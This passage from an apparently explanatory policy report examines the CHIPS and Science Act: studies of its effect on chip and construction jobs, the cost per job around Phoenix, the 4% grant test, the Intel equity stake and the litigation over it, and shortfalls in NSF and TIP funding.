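Chodorow-Reich's main objection is that the comparison counties together never had more than 3,000 chip workers, so their employment could hardly change, and subtracting that change removes almost nothing. The estimate of 110 jobs is therefore essentially the average growth in counties with chip plants, whatever caused it. The county records also leave out about a quarter of chip workers, because the government withholds figures that would reveal a single employer's payroll.

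When he instead compared chip employment with national employment in other high-tech industries, he still found that it had grown unusually fast after May 2021. He is less sure that the Act caused this growth. Nearly all of it came before Biden signed the Act, during a worldwide chip shortage. German employment in similar factories rose at about the same time, once he removed jumps that came from reclassifying plants.

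Verhoogen answered that the shortage had become severe by January 2021, five months before American hiring picked up. But companies could easily have taken five months to notice the shortage, decide to expand and hire people. Erten added that counties whose companies later won awards gained jobs compared with chip counties whose companies won none, though the gain was smaller. This comparison is a better test because both groups of counties had chip workers and went through the shortage.

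Goldberg accepts that companies hired in anticipation of the Act but doubts that the jobs lasted. National chip employment had lost almost all of its gain by February 2025, around the time of layoffs at Intel. She also suggests that some companies may have hired early to strengthen their applications. The study found no clear increase in total employment in the affected counties, so the new chip workers may have come from other local employers. John Haltiwanger, another economist at the discussion, noticed that much of the increase came from fewer plant closures and job cuts, and wondered whether the Act was propping up weak businesses.

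### Jobs around Phoenix

Wu and Liu made a detailed study of Maricopa County, which contains Phoenix and the new TSMC and Intel fabs. No single county resembles it closely, so they compared it with a weighted combination of counties. For each of 11 industries, they took the 40 counties nearest to Maricopa in employment, excluding its neighbors and any county with more than $10 billion in new chip investment. They chose the weights so that the combination followed Maricopa's trend before TSMC broke ground in April 2021. They estimated the investment's effect as the gap between Maricopa and the combination after that date.

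In 2025 Maricopa had about 26,500 more jobs than the stand-in. Construction accounted for 14,900 of them and the supply chain for 11,600. Since 2021, more than 80% of the supply-chain gains have been in wholesale trade and technical services, because TSMC's specialized suppliers still do most of their manufacturing elsewhere.

Chip manufacturing showed no measurable net gain in jobs. TSMC had hired more than 3,000 people in Arizona by early 2025, but Intel was cutting its workforce there. The estimate combines these gains and losses, so a new fab may still create manufacturing jobs.

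Wu and Liu put the cost at about $550,000 in federal grants per job, or close to $1 million with tax credits included. Earlier studies of economic stimulus found costs of $22,000 to $125,000 per job. Their calculation is rough, and some of its errors push in opposite directions:

- The $14.5 billion they count in grants equals the whole of TSMC's and Intel's awards, but part of Intel's was for Ohio and Oregon. This makes the cost per job too high.
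- They apply the 35% tax credit to the $32 billion originally budgeted for the first fabs. Fabs that opened before 2026 get only 25%, but TSMC has probably spent far more than it first budgeted.
- The grants also support fabs that have not opened yet. The cost per job should fall as those fabs hire, although the construction jobs will eventually end.
- The calculation treats every job as a result of federal money. If TSMC would have built its first fab anyway, each additional job cost more.

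Even with generous corrections, the cost remains in the hundreds of thousands of dollars per job.

### Why the studies differ, and what jobs leave out

Erten and colleagues found a gain in chip jobs and Wu and Liu did not, partly because they studied different periods. The national gain that Erten and colleagues found came almost entirely before the act was signed in August 2022. Wu and Liu's study of Phoenix runs to the end of 2025, so it includes more of Intel's job cuts.

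The comparison groups matter more. Wu and Liu compared Phoenix with counties that had at least 100 chip workers, and nearly all of the country's chip workers are in counties that Erten and colleagues treat as affected by the Act. If the Act raised chip employment by 12% in every county with a chip plant, Erten and colleagues would find a 12% gain, while Wu and Liu would find none in Phoenix because their comparison counties would also have grown by 12%. Wu and Liu therefore measure how much an enormous project adds beyond the change in other chip counties. In construction, by contrast, the national average of 136 to 203 extra jobs per county doesn't reflect the size of the Phoenix project, where thousands of people are building fabs.

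Neither result is a good measure of whether the country can get chips in a crisis. Fabs employ few people for their cost, and a fab that needs fewer workers provides just as many chips. In 2022 American chipmakers invested about $100,000 per employee, compared with $16,000 in manufacturing as a whole. TSMC expected its Arizona plan, then $65 billion, to create about 6,000 permanent jobs, or one for every $11 million.

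Goldberg would judge the Act by whether the new fabs are producing chips, how advanced those chips are and what they cost. The United States has made progress on production. It made no leading-edge logic chips at commercial scale in 2022, but TSMC's Phoenix site, which has about 3,500 employees, now makes processors in volume for Apple.

Phoenix is still behind Taiwan, however. AMD, an American chip designer, already sells server processors from a 2-nanometer generation that it plans to make in Arizona later. If TSMC completes every fab it has announced, about 30% of its capacity for 2-nanometer and newer chips will be in the state. Arizona's imports of chemicals, metal products and machinery from Taiwan have also risen relative to other states' since 2021. TSMC did not begin early construction of its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona until 2026. A blockade of Taiwan before that plant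 opens could leave Phoenix with processors it cannot package.

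## Did the government keep its terms? Equity stakes and science funding

When Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, the Commerce Department had signed nearly all the chip grants but had not paid out most of the money. On March 31, a few weeks after urging Congress to repeal the Act, he created an office in Commerce called the Investment Accelerator and put the chip program under it. According to the Congressional Research Service, the White House wanted the new office to negotiate "better CHIPS Act deals" than the Biden administration had.

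### The 4% test

In June 2025 the new Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, told a Senate committee that grants of "4% or less" of a project's total value seemed more appropriate. Biden's officials had aimed for 5% to 15%, and only two of the 40 projects had a grant of 5% or less.

TSMC already met the new standard when Lutnick described it. Its grant is about $6.6 billion, and the percentage has fallen each time the company announced a bigger plan:

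| Date | TSMC's planned investment in Arizona | Grant as a share of the plan |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | $65 billion | 10% |
| March 2025 | $165 billion | 4% |
| July 2026 | $265 billion | 2.5% |

The government still pays the same $6.6 billion it awarded for three fabs, although TSMC now plans ten. The government gets more for that money only if TSMC builds what it has announced and the grant influenced the larger plans. If TSMC dropped the later fabs, the grant would climb back toward 10% of the company's investment.

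The test also fits badly with the earlier aim of paying only for investment that would not otherwise happen. If a grant of 2.5% is enough to make a project go ahead, the company might well have built without help. A low percentage can therefore reflect either a good bargain or a wasted grant.

Micron's grant also fell below 4% of its planned investment because the company expanded its plans, even though Commerce raised the grant. Samsung's $4.7 billion grant is still 12.8% of its planned $37 billion investment. To reach 4%, Samsung would have to raise its investment to about $118 billion or give up about $3.2 billion of the grant. By July 2026 it had announced neither, and the Congressional Research Service had found no award that Commerce had publicly cut or canceled. But companies with grants above 4% had to plan their fabs without knowing whether Commerce would reopen the terms.

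### How Intel's grant became a shareholding

The administration made a much larger change to Intel's award. On August 22, 2025, Intel announced that the government would buy 433.3 million new shares at $20.47 each, a 9.9% stake. The $8.9 billion total was money the government had already awarded to Intel. Of this, $5.7 billion came from the unpaid part of its factory grant and $3.2 billion from Secure Enclave, the program for military chips. Intel had received another $2.2 billion of its grant before the deal.

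Intel gave up almost a tenth of the company and got much easier terms. The government agreed to pay the $5.7 billion promptly and released Intel from the construction and production milestones in its factory award. It also gave up its right to reclaim the $2.2 billion or to share in the profits of the subsidized projects. Intel still has to meet its obligations under Secure Enclave.

The government has no seat on Intel's board and must vote with the board on most matters. It also received a five-year warrant, which lets it buy a further 5% of Intel at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%.

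Intel's chief financial officer has described the deal as a way to discourage the company from selling its factories. If Intel sold them, the government could use its warrant to buy an extra 5% of the company at a discount, at the other shareholders' expense. At the early December 2026 share price of about $60, the government would pay a third of the market price. The penalty was much smaller when the two sides signed the deal, because the shares were then worth about $25.

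### What the stake is worth

On the day of the deal, Trump posted that the United States had paid nothing for shares worth about $11 billion. This is true only if the government would have had to pay Intel the $8.9 billion it gave for them anyway. Of that sum, $5.7 billion was for factories, and the government owed it only if Intel met its milestones. Intel had already delayed its Ohio site into the 2030s, so the government might have paid some of that money years later or never, and it gave up the chance to withhold it as part of the deal for the shares.

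Even so, the investment has done well so far. International Business Times' *Intel Stock Falls More Than 5% as Chip Sell-Off Erases Thursday Gains* (2026) gives a price of $59.70 at midday on December 4, which values the 433.3 million shares at about $26 billion, nearly three times what the government agreed to pay. More than a third of those shares are ones that Intel hands over only as it receives the Secure Enclave money. The government's percentage has fallen because Intel has sold new shares to others. Intel (2026) reported 5,026 million shares outstanding in April, which would make the full holding about 8.6%.

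*The Government's $37 Billion Intel Round Trip Is a Warning* (Phillips, 2026) puts the value of the government's Intel stake at $61 billion when the shares reached their record on June 22 and $24 billion on November 6. In July Trump said that "we made 60 or $70 billion in eight months," but even at the June peak the gain over the purchase price was about $52 billion. The government has not realized any of the gain by selling shares.

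### For and against the shareholding

The best argument for the stake is that the public shares in the gains. Commerce never expected to collect much from the profit-sharing terms in the Biden contracts, while the Intel shares are already worth billions more than they cost. The deal also partly addresses Senator Warren's objection to one-sided arrangements.

But Intel's share price can rise without Intel building fabs. Phillips reports that Intel's data center revenue rose 78% in the latest quarter, which helps the government as a shareholder whether or not the Ohio fab opens. If that fab looked unprofitable, canceling it could raise the value of the shares. Under the original contract, Commerce could have refused to pay for a fab that Intel did not build. It can no longer do so, and the warrant depends only on who owns the foundry.

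Critics also worry about favoritism. The government now owns part of one chipmaker while it pays grants to that company's rivals and sets the tariffs and export rules they all work under. The Congressional Research Service quotes a warning that this kind of intervention could bring "inefficiency, politicization, and favoritism." The government has also not treated all the grant winners alike, since GlobalFoundries confirmed that the government had taken no stake in it. Senator Todd Young, an Indiana Republican who helped write the Act, objects that it was never meant to have the government take shares in the companies it funded.

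Court documents give some support to the worry about political pressure. *'Rejection will have consequences'* (Stan, 2026), drawing on reporting by WIRED, recounts that Trump had called for the resignation of Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, earlier that August. A Commerce Department lawyer, David Shapiro, then told Intel's finance chief not to make the "mistake of thinking that this is a negotiation," according to Intel's notes. A summary for the directors says Shapiro accepted that they could refuse, but warned that refusal would have consequences he could not predict. He also advised Intel to consider the value of having the administration on its side, including with customers. The board's minutes describe the proposed economic terms as unattractive, but the directors approved the deal two days later.

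Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, is suing the company's directors, as well as Lutnick and the Commerce Department. He argues that no law allows the government to acquire Intel stock, that Intel received nothing meaningful in return because the money was already promised, and that the contract is therefore void. He also points out that the directors gained a large shareholder that must vote with them. Intel's lawyers reply that the board negotiated and won better terms, including immediate release of the grants.

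That reply is somewhat persuasive about what Intel received, since cash without milestones is worth more than a conditional promise, but it does not settle whether Commerce had the legal power to make the exchange. According to Justia's docket for *Paisner v. Tan et al* (2026), the case reached the federal court in Delaware in April 2026, and both Intel and the government asked the judge to dismiss it in May. The judge will hear the case on December 10. Intel had warned investors in August 2025 that the courts, Congress or a later administration could void the arrangement.

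### Natcast and the research awards

Commerce changed the research program more thoroughly. Biden's officials had chosen Natcast, a new nonprofit, to run the National Semiconductor Technology Center, a group of laboratories that companies and universities would share. Natcast was due to receive up to $7.4 billion, about two-thirds of the Act's $11 billion research fund.

In August 2025 Lutnick took back Natcast's money. He called Natcast a slush fund and argued that the Biden administration had broken federal law by setting up a corporation to do government work without permission from Congress. Natcast laid off most of its staff. Paisner's case against the Intel deal rests on a similar argument, that the Commerce Department acted without authority from Congress.

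Commerce has since awarded research money directly to companies, often in return for shares. In July 2026 it signed letters of intent to give $874 million to seven firms, mostly makers of AI hardware. Cytera praised these awards for going to bottlenecks. In September Commerce completed $775 million in awards to quantum computing companies. Both rounds gave the government equity.

Commerce has not limited the money to AI and quantum computing. Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026) describes four more letters of intent, from October:

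- Helion, up to $175 million for high-voltage chips and power modules used in fusion energy
- Commonwealth Fusion Systems, up to $85 million for electronics used in fusion research
- Vertical Semiconductor, up to $73 million for chips that deliver power efficiently to advanced computers
- Sibelco, up to $56 million for purifying the quartz used in chipmaking

In November Commerce also signed a final award of up to $38 million with Diraq, a quantum computing company, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS R&D Award with Diraq* (2026).

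The July and October sums may shrink, because a letter of intent is as easy to abandon as the preliminary terms that left 12 chip companies waiting.

In one respect, equity stakes make more sense in young research companies than in Intel, because most such companies fail and the government can use its gains from the few successes to cover some of the losses. But a company that develops a technology with its own award can keep it from competitors, whereas Natcast's laboratories would have been open to many firms, including ones too small to buy their own equipment. The public may therefore get a financial return but lose some of the wider benefit that justified paying for the research.

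The administration has also sought equity in exchange for manufacturing support. In January 2026, USA Rare Earth, a minerals company, received a non-binding offer on these terms for $277 million in grants and up to $1.3 billion in loans from CHIPS Act funds. EconoTimes' *Trump Weighs U.S. Government Stake in Nvidia After Intel Deal* reported on December 1 that White House officials were urging serious consideration of a stake in Nvidia. Trump had not raised the idea with the company. Nvidia has no trouble raising money, so buying a stake would be hard to defend as filling a gap in private investment.

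### What happened to the science money

The CHIPS and Science Act authorized more money for the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's university research, but Congress never provided most of the increase.

The Act authorized $81 billion for NSF for fiscal 2023 through 2027. About a quarter, or $20 billion, was for the Directorate for Technology, Innovation and Partnerships (TIP), which NSF had created in March 2022, a few months before the Act wrote it into law, to help turn research into products and companies. An earlier version of the bill would have given TIP about two-thirds of the new money. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank that favors government support for technology, blames universities for the reduction. Its *Congress Should Fully Fund NSF’s TIP Directorate to Make America More Competitive* (2025) argues that they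 lobbied for funding with fewer conditions.

Spread evenly, $20 billion would have given TIP $4 billion a year. President Biden requested only about $880 million for fiscal 2023, $1.2 billion for 2024 and $900 million for 2025. TIP received a little over $600 million in 2024. In a June 2025 paper whose title called for full funding, even ITIF asked Congress for only $1 billion for the coming year.

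NSF's overall funding also fell short of its authorization, but by a smaller proportion. The authorization averaged about $16 billion a year, and Congress provided $8.75 billion for fiscal 2026, a little over half. TIP fared worse partly because Congress gives NSF one large sum for research and lets it divide most of the money. A new directorate has to compete with older ones that already support thousands of scientists. Federal Budget IQ reports that in the 2026 law, Congress told NSF "to equitably distribute funding" among its basic research directorates and TIP. That protects TIP from being singled out for cuts but makes it difficult for NSF to expand TIP at the other directorates' expense.

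### What TIP built with less

TIP's best-known program is the Regional Innovation Engines, which pay groups of universities, companies and local governments to build up a technology industry outside the established centers. NSF chose the first ten in January 2024. Each received $15 million for two years and could get as much as $160 million over ten years. Paying all ten in full would cost an average of $160 million a year. Congress allowed up to $200 million for the program in 2026, which is enough to sustain the first ten but leaves little for new ones.

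TIP also runs NSF's grants for start-ups and has moved further into AI. It offered up to $100 million for a network of laboratories where researchers can run experiments remotely with the help of AI. NSF's *FY 2026 Budget Request to Congress* describes TIP as a way to speed up work on AI, quantum technology and biotechnology and to outcompete foreign adversaries.

The Trump administration favors that purpose but has proposed much less money for the foundation that pays for it. Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)* lists TIP, AI and quantum science as the three priorities in the 2026 request. That request would have cut NSF's budget by more than half, to about $3.9 billion, but Congress rejected the cut. For fiscal 2027, the administration asked to cut NSF by 54%, to about $4 billion, and NIST, which houses the chip program, by 28%, according to APS News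 (2026).

The White House has defended the cuts by arguing that NSF spent too much on climate, social science and other research of little public value, and that it could protect AI and quantum work while shrinking the rest. ITIF supports TIP because it thinks that, to compete with China, the United States needs an agency to help move its discoveries into industry. The country is already good at discovery, in ITIF's view. ITIF would also transfer two older programs for research with companies into TIP. It accepts that TIP should have to prove its worth and recommends frequent performance reviews.

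The White House's argument is a weak reason to cut TIP itself, since TIP works on the technologies the administration wants to favor. Those technologies are also hard to separate from the rest of NSF's work. TIP helps companies use discoveries the other directorates fund, so it would eventually have less to work with if Congress cut basic research by half.

TIP has also had to deal with disruption inside the government. The law authorizing federal research grants to small businesses, which TIP's start-up program depends on, had lapsed by the time Congress finished the 2026 budget in January. NSF also reorganized its staff, which it said would bring TIP's structure closer to its priorities. Gracie Narcho, who helped design TIP before it had a name and helped lead it from the start, announced her retirement in NSF's *TIP Leadership Update*.

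Trump canceled $234 million that Congress had already appropriated to NSF for research facilities in fiscal 2025. Congress had labeled the money emergency funding, and Trump decided that the need was not an emergency. *Trump Administration FY 2027 Budget Request Reiterates Proposals for Research Cuts*, from the mechanical engineering society ASME, describes Congress's refusal to make the 2026 cuts as a sign of lasting bipartisan support for research. That support has kept NSF close to its old size but has not produced the larger foundation that Congress authorized in 2022. The authorization expires at the end of fiscal 2027, which began in October.
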